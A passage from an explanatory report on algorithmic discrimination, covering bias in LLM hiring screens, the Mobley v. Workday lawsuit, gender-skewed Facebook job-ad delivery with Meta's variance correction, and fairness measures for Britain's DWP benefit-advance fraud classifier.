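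The models' training probably matters too. Companies train chat models to avoid prejudiced answers, which may make some of them overcorrect. The ranking models that Wilson and Caliskan tested are closer to the raw associations in text. None of these experiments isolates the effect of this training, however.

The wording of the request can also change the result. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that telling the model not to discriminate removed the bias in simple tests. The bias came back when the tests included ordinary details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of women over men and Black candidates over white ones.

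An employer therefore can't infer from any of these results which group its own system favors. Newer models have replaced most of those in the experiments. Tests that swap names, like the insurance audits that used matched profiles, also can't detect discrimination through proxies such as career breaks.

### The lawsuit against Workday

In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, whose software employers use to collect and process job applications. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's AI hiring tools and got none of them. Two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are Workday customers, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

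The best-documented tool is Candidate Skills Match. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), it extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday added two more tools when it bought HiredScore in 2024. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Customers decide whether to switch these features on.

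The plaintiffs also challenge the Workday Assessment Connector, which they allege learns from a company's current employees and recommends fewer members of a protected group if it detects that the employer disfavours them. That would be label bias, as in the example above. Workday told the court that the connector only links to other companies' AI features, but had introduced no evidence for this when the court ruled in May 2025.

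Judge Rita Lin threw out the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. The remaining claims are of disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. Mobley's original complaint concerned race, age and disability. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, the plaintiffs asked in November 2025 to add sex discrimination, and the court let them. The law firm Maynard Nexsen lists sex among the claims that have survived Workday's attempts to have them dismissed.

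### Can applicants sue the software company?

Workday argued that it could not be liable under employment law because it was not the applicants' employer. In 2024 Judge Lin ruled that the plaintiffs could sue it as an agent of the employers. The plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that employers handed Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting or advancing applicants. The law firm Akin Gump notes that the ruling relied heavily on how much of the decision the software allegedly automated.

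The judge contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refused to interview anyone above a cutoff, the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because the employer chose the rule. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's software does more than carry out the employer's rule, because it recommends some candidates over others. The judge assumed that their factual allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, so the plaintiffs still have to prove them.

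In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people must choose to join. It is open to anyone aged 40 or over who has applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and was "denied employment recommendations". Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the person's application and produced a result other than a recommendation to hire. Workday must also have passed that result to the employer or rejected the person automatically. A "low" rating from Candidate Skills Match could be enough. The judge left the parties to work out whether "fair" or "good" would also count.

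The court applied a lenient standard at this step because its only effect was to let the plaintiffs notify other applicants. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Judge Lin replied that the court should not withhold notice just because the alleged discrimination was widespread.

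Two later rulings also went mostly against Workday. In March 2026, HR Dive (2026) reports, the judge held that job applicants as well as existing employees can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. In July she refused to let the company appeal immediately against that ruling, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In the other ruling, in June, she let claims under California law go ahead because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. She rejected the argument that Workday could be liable under that law only if its customers were. But she struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools to hire its own staff.

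### Workday's defence

After the June ruling, Workday called the allegations false (ITPro, *'The claims in the suit are false'*). It told Fortune (2025) that its customers keep full control of their hiring, and that its tools only compare the qualifications in an application with those the employer asks for. It also said it does not train the tools to use or identify characteristics like race, age or disability.

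If this is right, the tools are blind models. That answers an accusation of direct discrimination, but a blind model can still use proxies for age. Judge Lin noted that the parties could probably use graduation year and work experience as a proxy for age to find people to notify. A classifier could in principle use the same information. The public record doesn't contain enough detail to tell whether a comparison of skills does so. An older programmer might list languages that few adverts still mention, which would lower the match, but might also have far more of the skills that adverts do mention.

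Workday's point about control has some merit. Two employers can turn on the same feature, but one might read every application and the other only those with a "strong" match, so the same rating would do much more harm at the second. The judge answered in the 2025 order that the plaintiffs could still use statistics to prove the overall effect of a common system, even if that effect varied between employers, and that Workday could show later that the system was not uniform.

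### Why a pile of rejections proves little

Mobley's more than 100 rejections look unusual beside the overall figures. According to the plaintiffs, who cite a Workday witness, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application independently had about a one-in-13 chance of an offer, only about one person in 2,700 would get no offer from 100 applications.

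But applicants' chances vary a great deal. Someone with a 2% chance of an offer from each application has a 13% chance of getting none from 100 applications. People also tend to stop applying once they find a job, so those who have sent hundreds of applications mostly have low chances, for whatever reason. Four other people over 40 told the court that they had applied for hundreds of jobs and been rejected nearly every time, but younger people rejected just as often had no reason to come forward in a lawsuit about age.

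Quick rejections are also ambiguous evidence. Mobley and others received some rejections within hours, which suggests that no person had considered their applications carefully. But an employer's own rule, such as automatically rejecting anyone without a required licence, could work just as quickly, and the court excluded people screened out only by such rules.

Even a complete count of rejected older applicants would not show how often the software rejects them, unless we also knew how many applied. In this invented example, the software declines to recommend 360 people under 40 and 300 people aged 40 or over. The right-hand columns give two possible pools of older applicants.

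| | Under 40 | 40 or over, smaller pool | 40 or over, larger pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not recommended | 360 | 300 | 300 |
| Recommended | 240 | 100 | 200 |
| All applicants | 600 | 400 | 500 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 25% | 40% |

The software recommends older applicants five-eighths as often as younger ones in the smaller pool and equally often in the larger pool, although it turns down the same number of older people in both.

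### What the plaintiffs would have to measure

According to the 2025 order, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity that disadvantages the protected group, identify the practice they blame, and show that it caused the disparity.

To show a disparity, they need the age and rating of everyone who applied for the same jobs, including the successful applicants. They also have to compare people within each job before combining the results. Suppose that 100 younger and 400 older people apply for senior posts, and the software recommends 20% of each group. For junior posts, 400 younger and 100 older people apply, and it recommends 50% of each group. Overall, it recommends 220 of the 500 younger people (44%) and 130 of the 500 older people (26%), even though both groups had the same rate within each type of job. The gap arises because more of the older people applied for the senior posts,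 which were harder to get. Pooling different jobs can also hide a real gap.

A lower rating also has to affect someone's chances. One way to test this is to compare the same employers' interview rates before and after they switched the feature on. If they had interviewed 10% of younger and 8% of older applicants before, and 10% and 5% afterwards, the gap would have grown from two points to five. The extra three points could be due to the feature, provided nothing else changed, such as the jobs on offer or the people who applied.

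Such a comparison would not show whether the ratings were inaccurate. If older applicants lacked the listed skills more often, the tool could rate skills correctly and still disadvantage them. To check the ratings' accuracy, someone would need to know how well applicants with a given rating could do the job, but employers have no performance records for the people they turned down.

### Who has the data

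On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Workday stores the applications, but under its contract each customer owns its own data (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The contract lets Workday disclose data under a court order, but in Beeler's view this did not give it the legal right to obtain the data on demand, which the rules of evidence-gathering require. Some employers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Beeler encouraged both sides to work out a solution together.

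The plaintiffs' lawyers had also lost time. They received a list of customers in October 2025 but had not subpoenaed any of them by mid-January, two days before their main motion was due. Judge Lin wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", and questioned whether they could adequately represent so many people.

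Workday has tested its own tools for bias, but Beeler let it keep those results secret too. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the results. Beeler decided that Workday had not waived the privilege by mentioning the tests in a published fact sheet. Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that other companies have their lawyers direct such tests so that the results are privileged. A company that does this can tell customers it tests for bias without showing rejected applicants the results.

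Beeler did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, since the company hires with the same tools. These reports may show what Workday knew about possible disparities, but they are a poor substitute for applicant data. The standard federal report, the EEO-1, counts employees by sex, race and type of job, but not by age, and it does not cover unsuccessful applicants.

The plaintiffs asked the court on 14 September 2026 to certify nationwide classes, which would cover everyone who fits the description, not just those who sign up. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday says that for the great majority of those people there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says that the plaintiffs'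 expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

According to Workday's filings, the plaintiffs' written statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This makes it harder to infer from the rejections alone that the features harmed the plaintiffs, who fared badly even where the features were off. But it is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because people who are turned down almost everywhere could hardly do worse at the 112 employers, and the comparison includes no younger applicants.

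Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to pursue their age claims separately, and each will need statistics on thousands of other applicants to support their claim. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate.

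## Job adverts: how predicted clicks divide men and women

When an employer advertises a job on Facebook, software also decides which users see the advert, by predicting who will respond. Researchers have repeatedly found that it shows some job adverts mostly to men and others mostly to women, even when the advertiser wanted to reach both.

### How a platform chooses who sees an advert

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) divides online advertising into two stages. First the advertiser supplies the text and picture, chooses an audience (such as all adults in one country), and sets a budget and an objective (such as clicks). Then the platform delivers the advert by choosing who in that audience sees it.

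Discrimination can happen when an advertiser chooses an audience, or at delivery, when the platform picks who in that audience sees the advert. In 2017 journalists at ProPublica reported that dozens of companies were using Facebook's audience settings to keep job adverts from older workers. To settle several lawsuits, Facebook agreed in 2019 to stop advertisers from choosing audiences by age, sex or postcode for jobs, housing and credit. The change did not affect delivery, and Ali and colleagues point out that it may have made delivery more important, because an advertiser with fewer settings leaves the platform a larger audience to pick from.

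Whenever Facebook has space to show a user an advert, it holds an auction among the adverts whose chosen audience includes that user. The highest "total value" wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. The advertiser usually sets only a budget, and Facebook places the bids.

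In an invented example, a garage advertises for a mechanic and bids €1 per click. It targets 100,000 men and 100,000 women. The predicted chance of a click averages 1.1% for men and 1.0% for women, and in both groups it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. If advert quality is ignored and the best rival advert is always worth 1.3 cents, the garage's advert is shown only to users whose predicted chance of a click is above 1.3%.

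| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen audience | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Average predicted chance of a click | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Users who see the advert | 2,275 | 135 |
| Expected clicks | 30 | 2 |

Men make up 94% of the people who see the advert, but women would account for 48% of the clicks if everyone in the chosen audience saw it. The bell curves of predicted clicks for men and women overlap considerably, but the garage can afford to show the advert only to the people judged most likely to click, few of whom are women.

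The split between men and women depends heavily on the competition. If rival adverts were worth 1 cent, the garage would reach 84% of the men and half of the women, and its audience would be 63% male. The split also depends on how much data the platform has about each user. If it had only their sex, it would predict a 1.1% chance of a click for every man and 1.0% for every woman, and at a price of 1.05 cents no woman would see the advert.

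### The Facebook experiments of 2019

Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on real adverts to find out how Facebook delivered them. They advertised eleven kinds of job, using five pictures for each. All the adverts ran for the same 24 hours with the same target audience and bidding strategy, so they faced the same competition from other advertisers. The people who saw the lumberjack adverts were about 90% male, while those who saw the supermarket cashier adverts were 85% female.

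An advert's budget also affected who saw it. When the researchers ran identical adverts with daily budgets from $1 to $50, the share of men in the audience fell from over 55% at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest. This is probably because advertisers compete harder for women's attention, so a low-budget advert loses more of the auctions to reach women. An employer with little money could therefore end up with a mostly male audience even if no one had predicted women's interest in the job.

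The picture had a larger effect. An advert about bodybuilding went mostly to men and one about cosmetics mostly to women. When the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the proportions reversed within an hour. Men's and women's click rates had not changed noticeably, so Facebook was probably not reacting to users' responses.

To test this, the researchers made pictures that were 98% transparent. Users saw a white square, but a computer could still read the image. When the researchers targeted all American adults, the audience was about 60% men for adverts with invisible "masculine" pictures and about 45% men for those with invisible "feminine" ones. The visible versions gave much the same results. Facebook was evidently classifying the pictures automatically and using the classification to decide who saw the adverts.

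The researchers tested only their own adverts, so the experiment doesn't establish that lumberjack adverts in general reach mostly men. Facebook also has a possible defence for the job adverts. If more men than women in the chosen audience were qualified to fell trees, an algorithm that selected for qualifications would show the lumberjack advert to men more often.

### Jobs that need the same skills

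Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test to rule out that explanation. They advertised pairs of real vacancies that required similar qualifications but were at companies, or in trades, with different proportions of women.

| Job | More male workforce | More female workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 98% of drivers are men | Instacart: over half of drivers are women |
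| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of all staff are women | Netflix: 35% of technical staff are women |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: 18% of sales staff at car dealers are women | Reeds Jewelers: 62% of sales staff at jewellers are women |

Someone who can deliver pizza can also deliver groceries, so if a platform considered only qualifications, both adverts in a pair should reach about the same share of women. The researchers ran the two adverts in each pair at the same time for the same audience, and repeated each comparison with three audiences.

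In all nine comparisons on Facebook, the advert for the job with more women in its existing workforce reached a significantly higher proportion of women. For example, relatively more women saw the Netflix vacancy than the Nvidia one. The researchers had asked Facebook to show these adverts to people likely to take an action such as applying. When they instead asked it to reach as many people as possible, the gaps became smaller, but seven of the nine were still significant.

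On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons was significant, and so narrowly that it could easily be chance. But this test was less sensitive than the one on Facebook. LinkedIn does not tell advertisers the sex of an advert's viewers, so the researchers had to infer it from the viewers' county, which they could not do for roughly a third or more of the views. In one trial, women were 49% of the identified audience for Domino's and 54% for Instacart, a gap too small to be significant with so few people. The results suggest that LinkedIn's delivery was more even than Facebook's, but do not prove that it was neutral.

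### The Dutch and French findings

Later tests in Europe found splits as wide as those of 2019. In Britain, the campaign group Global Witness found that 96% of the people who saw its advert for mechanics were men, and 95% of those who saw its advert for nursery nurses were women. In 2022 and 2023 it ran adverts in several more countries, including France and the Netherlands. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9% of the audience for stereotypically male jobs such as mechanic, and women 78.6% of the audience for stereotypically female jobs such as preschool teacher. The adverts were for real vacancies from the job site Indeed and used neutral pictures and wording, as a lawyer for the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann said in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık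 Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026).

Global Witness and women's groups took these results to the authorities in both countries. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, which owns Facebook, discriminated indirectly by sex when it showed job adverts to Dutch users. The petition had also raised age discrimination, which the finding did not cover.

*The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, summarises the Institute's reasoning. Showing job adverts is a service under Dutch equal treatment law. The Global Witness research was enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to refute. The complainants therefore did not have to explain how the algorithm worked, which only Meta could have done. Meta also had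 a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it found, and it had not shown that it did so.

According to MediaLaws, Meta acknowledged that its algorithm can use data on users' sex and did not refute that this could promote stereotyping. A company spokesperson had said that Meta does not let advertisers target job adverts by gender. This is true but does not answer the complaint, because Global Witness had chosen a neutral audience and the split between men and women arose when Meta delivered the adverts.

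On 10 October 2025, France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, similarly found that Meta's system treats Facebook users differently because of their gender, and classed this as indirect discrimination. Meta rejected the ruling in early November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* reports that the ombudsman recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave it three months to report on its measures. The Dutch institute also told Meta to revise its algorithm, but the institute's opinions are not legally binding.

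### How the American correction works

In the United States, Meta had already agreed to change how it delivers adverts. In 2022 it settled a Justice Department case over housing adverts by promising to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. It later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts.

The system compares the people who see an advert with the people who could have seen it. For sex, it calculates men's and women's shares of all the adverts that Meta showed to the chosen audience in the past 30 days, then their shares of the views of this particular advert. The "variance" is half the sum of the two differences, ignoring their signs. If the garage's eligible audience is 50% male and its actual audience 94% male, the variance is:

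½ × (|0.50 − 0.94| + |0.50 − 0.06|) = 0.44, or 44%

An advert's variance by sex is the share of views that would have to move from men to women for the advert to match its eligible audience. The settlement required this variance to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 views.

To reduce the variance, the system raises or lowers the bid for particular users. In the example, bidding 8% more for women would make a woman with a 1.2% chance of clicking worth 1.3 cents, and as many women as men would see the advert. Meta's software has to correct the imbalance through proxies, because it works from a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the variance, and isn't given the user's sex.

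Imana and colleagues tested the system in their 2025 study by running 36 pairs of identical adverts, with the correction applied to one advert in each pair. It worked well for race, where the variance was above 10% in all 18 tests without the correction and below 10% in all 18 with it. The results are weak evidence of whether it works for sex, because the variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests without the correction.

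The correction also reduced the number of people adverts reached on the same budget by an average of 9.8%, and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of six tests with a hair-product advert, both of the groups compared saw less of it. A different method, splitting the advertiser's budget between groups, reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so these losses were avoidable.

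The correction may be much weaker for job adverts. The researchers labelled the hair-product advert as housing, employment or credit to turn the system on, then measured the share of Black users among those who saw it. The share was 60–65% without the correction. It fell to 43–44% when the advert was labelled as housing, close to the estimated target of 42%, but only to 55–60% when it was labelled as employment or credit. The test covered one advert and only race, but it suggests that Meta did less where the settlement did not require it to act.

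The settlement's measure also has a loophole, because it counts views rather than people. If 100 men each saw an advert once and one woman saw it 100 times, the advert would count as perfectly balanced.

### Does the system only follow users' preferences?

Facebook told Global Witness that its system tries to "serve people ads they will be most interested in". This is a reasonable aim. If men are more likely to respond to a mechanic's vacancy, showing it mostly to men gets the garage more applicants for its money, and users see fewer adverts that bore them. Few people would object if cosmetics adverts went mostly to women for the same reason.

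This defence clearly fails for the invisible pictures. Users saw the same white square and text whichever picture lay underneath, so their preferences could not explain why the audiences differed. The budget effect doesn't reflect interest in the job either, since it depends on what other advertisers will pay for women's attention.

The pairs of jobs with equal qualifications are less decisive. They rule out a difference in skill, but women might still prefer working for Netflix to working for Nvidia. Outside researchers cannot check how accurate Meta's predictions are for individual men and women, because Meta shows advertisers how many men and women viewed an advert and clicked on it, but not the chance of a click it predicted for each user.

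Even perfect predictions would not make the audience match people's preferences. In the garage example, women would provide 48% of the clicks if everyone saw the advert, but they make up only 6% of the people who see it. The auction turns a slight difference in average interest into an audience that is almost all men. The average man does not see the advert, and neither do the thousands of women who are as likely as he is to click.

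Using clicks as the label can cause label bias, as hiring records can, because a click records a moment's interest, not whether someone could do the job or would have applied after thinking about it. Errors are also hard to correct, as they are in hiring, because the platform can learn about women's interest only from the few women it shows the advert to.

### A loss that leaves no trace

A woman who never sees the garage's advert loses a chance to apply, which matters less if she could find the vacancy elsewhere. The jobs in the Global Witness tests were also on Indeed, where anyone searching for mechanic's work could have found them. The loss is greater for someone who was not looking for work, or who had never considered the trade but might have after seeing the advert. None of these audits measured how many applications or jobs anyone lost.

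Unlike the man whom Svea refused credit in Finland, someone who isn't shown a job advert receives no refusal and so doesn't know to ask for a reason. Ali and colleagues contrast Facebook with newspapers, magazines and television. A woman can pick up a magazine aimed at men and read its job adverts, but she can't look at a man's Facebook feed in the same way. She can delete some of the interests that Facebook has inferred about her, but she can't correct an inference that she is not interested in something.

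The employer is in a better position to notice, because Facebook gives advertisers a breakdown of their audience by sex. But an employer who doesn't check the breakdown sees only the applications. If everyone who clicks on the garage's advert applies, the garage receives 30 applications from men and two from women, and may conclude that women do not want to be mechanics. If it then interviews 15 of the men and one of the women, its selection rate is 50% for both sexes, and an audit of its hiring would find no disparity.

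## Fraud checks on British benefit claims: age and nationality

Unlike job adverts, fraud checks disadvantage the people the software selects. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a classifier to find possibly fraudulent requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. According to the department's figures, the classifier flags older people and non-UK nationals far more often than others. Its flags are also less often correct for older people, but they are correct about as often for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals. Whether the checks treat non-UK nationals unfairly therefore depends on how fairness is measured.

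### How the checks work

People who claim Universal Credit can ask for a repayable advance to cover their bills until the first payment arrives. In the financial year 2024–25 the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, a little under £600 each. Staff used to see every applicant in person first. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) recounts that the department then let people apply online, and that in the first 18 months there were an estimated 100,000 fraudulent requests, worth between £98 million and £147 million.

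The department has used the classifier since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). The classifier learned from the outcomes of past requests for advances. If a new request scores above the threshold, the department holds back the payment, the claimant has to find and send more evidence, and a caseworker approves or refuses the advance. A claimant whose request fails can make another, and the department decides separately on the Universal Credit claim itself.

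Caseworkers do not see the score and are not told that a request came from the model. They receive a random control sample as well, which includes requests that the model rated as low risk. They therefore cannot assume that every request they review is suspicious, and the department can find out how much fraud the model misses. The sample can also help limit feedback loops, since the department retrains the model on caseworkers' decisions.

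DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the first detailed fairness assessment the department published, reports a median delay of one day for flagged requests that caseworkers approved. Other fraud checks take equally long, and claimants whom no check flags usually get their money the same day. The median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and it excludes honest people whose requests caseworkers wrongly refused.

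### The department's case for the model

The department argues that it can't ignore people who try to steal from it, and that asking every claimant for proof would add a step. The model lets staff concentrate on the riskiest requests. In 2024–25, caseworkers found fraud 2.9 times as often among flagged requests as in the control sample.

The department describes this sample as a random selection of low-risk requests combined "in equal proportions" with a random selection of high-risk ones. If that meant half of each, fraud would be at least half as common in the sample as among the flagged requests, so the model could not do more than twice as well. The figure of 2.9 makes sense if the department instead drew the same percentage of each kind, so that the sample resembles all requests.

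Read this way, it is a good argument for the model. Suppose the model flags 2% of requests and 30% of those are fraudulent. In 1,000 requests it then finds 6 frauds, and 14 honest claimants have to send in evidence. If staff checked requests at random, about 10% would be fraudulent, so they would have to check 58 requests, 52 of them honest, to find 6 frauds.

However, the model finds little fraud. If it flags 2% of requests and does 2.9 times as well as chance, it catches less than 6% of the fraud that caseworkers would find by checking everyone. Schofield (2025), then the department's most senior official, told MPs in the letter *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that caseworkers had refused about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, which saved less than £5 million. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, adds that the department has no estimate of what the model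 costs, because it can't separate this from its other spending on data analysis.

In a December 2025 transparency record, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department says the model helped cut fraud in advances by more than half. The department now estimates that fraud and error in advances total between £0 and £60 million a year. By Schofield's figures, the model directly prevented less than £2 million a year, so most of the fall must have come from other controls or from deterrence. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall's sister publication that such small gains raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate.

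### What the July 2025 assessment found

The department keeps the number of flagged requests secret. It gives each group's selection rate and hit rate only as multiples of a comparison group's rates, and it counts a flag as right if the caseworker refused the advance. The last column of the table is an unpublished calculation based on the assumptions that the model flags 2% of requests in each comparison group and that 30% of those flags are right, which leaves 14 wrong flags per 1,000 requests.

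| Group (and comparison group) | Relative selection rate | Relative hit rate | The department's reading | Wrong flags per 1,000 requests, if the comparison group has 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent | 32 |
| Aged 16–24 (35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent | 21 |
| Aged 25–34 (35–44) | 1.13 | 1.22 | Consistent | 14 |
| Aged 45–54 (35–44) | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent | 20 |
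| Aged 55–65 (35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent | 46 |
| Aged 66 or over (35–44) | 49.24 | 0.23 | Inconsistent | – |
| Couples (single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent | 15 |
| Reported an illness (did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent | 6 |

The assumed rates are probably too high. They imply 6 correct flags per 1,000 requests in the comparison groups. If the model scores around a million requests a year, as Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports, 7,000 refusals in three years come to only about 2 per 1,000. But the comparison by nationality hardly depends on the assumed rates. At any hit rate up to 50%, wrong flags are about 2.3 times as common for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals.

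The model is less accurate for people aged 55 to 65 than for people aged 35 to 44. It flagged the older group 2.80 times as often, and those flags were right little more than half as often. Age is the only protected characteristic among the model's inputs. According to the National Audit Office, the department includes it because age can affect the size of the advance. But the basic rate of Universal Credit changes with age only at 25, so this is a weak reason for a model to distinguish a 60-year-old from a 40-year-old. The auditors had already mentioned some evidence of bias towards older claimants in an earlier report, described in UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. That evidence had led the department to analyse the model's fairness every week.

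The figure of 49 for people aged 66 or over comes from 0.1% of the requests in the data, perhaps a thousand people. Hardly anyone that old can get Universal Credit, except through a partner or after a move from tax credits, an older benefit. The model therefore had few such people to learn from, and the exact multiple is unreliable, though the small sample is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The flagging rates are secret, but the model can't flag more than 100% of the oldest group, so unless the multiple is badly wrong, it flagged at most about 2% of people aged 35 to 44.

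The department did not test whether the model treats men and women differently. It asks claimants optional questions about their protected characteristics, and it analyses the answers only if at least 70% of people gave one. Too few flagged claimants did, whereas everyone has to give a date of birth. The rule makes some sense, because people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer, and a fraudster with an invented identity could well skip them. But it means the assessment can't show whether the model flags women more often than men. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination", Trendall reports. The department could at least ask flagged claimants again, since they have to send in evidence anyway.

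### Equal hit rates, unequal errors

The result for nationality is harder to judge than the one for age, because two common measures of fairness give conflicting results. This can happen even when a classifier works equally well for both groups. The next table compares the 1,000 insurance claims used earlier to define the measures with a hypothetical second group of 1,000, in which fraud is twice as common but the hit rate and detection rate are the same.

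| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims (base rate) | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Flagged claims | 120 | 240 |
| Flagged correctly | 60 | 120 |
| Hit rate | 50% | 50% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 60% |
| Honest claims flagged | 60 of 900 | 120 of 800 |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 15% |

Honest people in the second group are more than twice as likely to face an investigation. To see why, let b be the base rate. Correct flags make up a share b × detection rate of all claims. For each correct flag there are (1 − hit rate) ÷ hit rate wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the honest share of claims, 1 − b, gives:

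false positive rate = b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 − hit rate) ÷ hit rate × detection rate

For the second group this is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 × 0.6 = 15%. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for risk scores. If two groups have different base rates and the classifier makes mistakes, it can't have the same hit rate, detection rate and false positive rate in both. The insurer could raise the threshold for the second group until its false positive rate fell to 6.7%. But the insurer would catch less of that group's fraud, and its flags would usually be right more often for that group than for the first.

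The figures for nationality show the same pattern. Caseworkers refuse flagged requests from non-UK nationals about as often as flagged requests from UK nationals, so the department can say that a flag means the same for both. But under the assumed rates, the model wrongly flags 32 of every 1,000 requests from non-UK nationals and 14 of every 1,000 from UK nationals, so an honest claimant from outside the UK is more than twice as likely to have to look for extra documents.

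A model with better information would make fewer mistakes in both groups, so the formula doesn't prove that this gap is unavoidable. The published figures also don't make clear whether fraud is more common in requests from non-UK nationals.

### What the department calls a "good" outcome

The department calls a disparity a "good" outcome if the two ratios are consistent. It takes consistency to suggest that the model flags a group in line with the amount of fraud in that group's requests. In practice, it checks whether both ratios are above one or both are below one.

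This is partly reasonable, because a fraud model that flagged every kind of request equally often would be useless. The department also warns against concluding that people in a heavily flagged group cheat more, because fraudsters lie about their circumstances. If someone in Britain invents a newly arrived foreign claimant, the fraudulent request is counted in the figures for non-UK nationals, although no foreigner did anything wrong. That is a fair point about the statistics, but honest claimants whose requests resemble the invented one still face extra checks.

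The test is poor because it uses only the direction of the ratios. Claimants aged 16 to 24 pass it with about 21 wrong flags per 1,000 requests, while those aged 45 to 54 fail it with about 20. Flags on couples are right only a quarter as often as flags on single claimants, yet couples also pass, and the department counts this as a sign that the model works well. Under the assumed rates, couples would get about as many wrong flags as single people, even though the model flags them less often. Non-UK nationals would pass if their relative hit rate rose from 0.97 to 1.05, which would spare about one honest claimant per 1,000 requests.

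Researchers more often compare the hit rates alone. If flags on one group are right less often, the authority seems to be flagging that group on weaker evidence. There is no sign of this for nationality, but there is for couples, people who reported an illness and everyone over 45. For three of the characteristics in the table, this comparison leads to the opposite conclusion from the department's.

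The results for illness also complicate an earlier complaint. The Public Law Project had said that the system discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. In 2024–25 the model flagged people who had reported an illness only about a third as often as others, but when it did flag them it was wrong more often. (The question about illness covers conditions that are not legally disabilities, so this is only indirect evidence about disabled people.)

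### What a hit rate can hide

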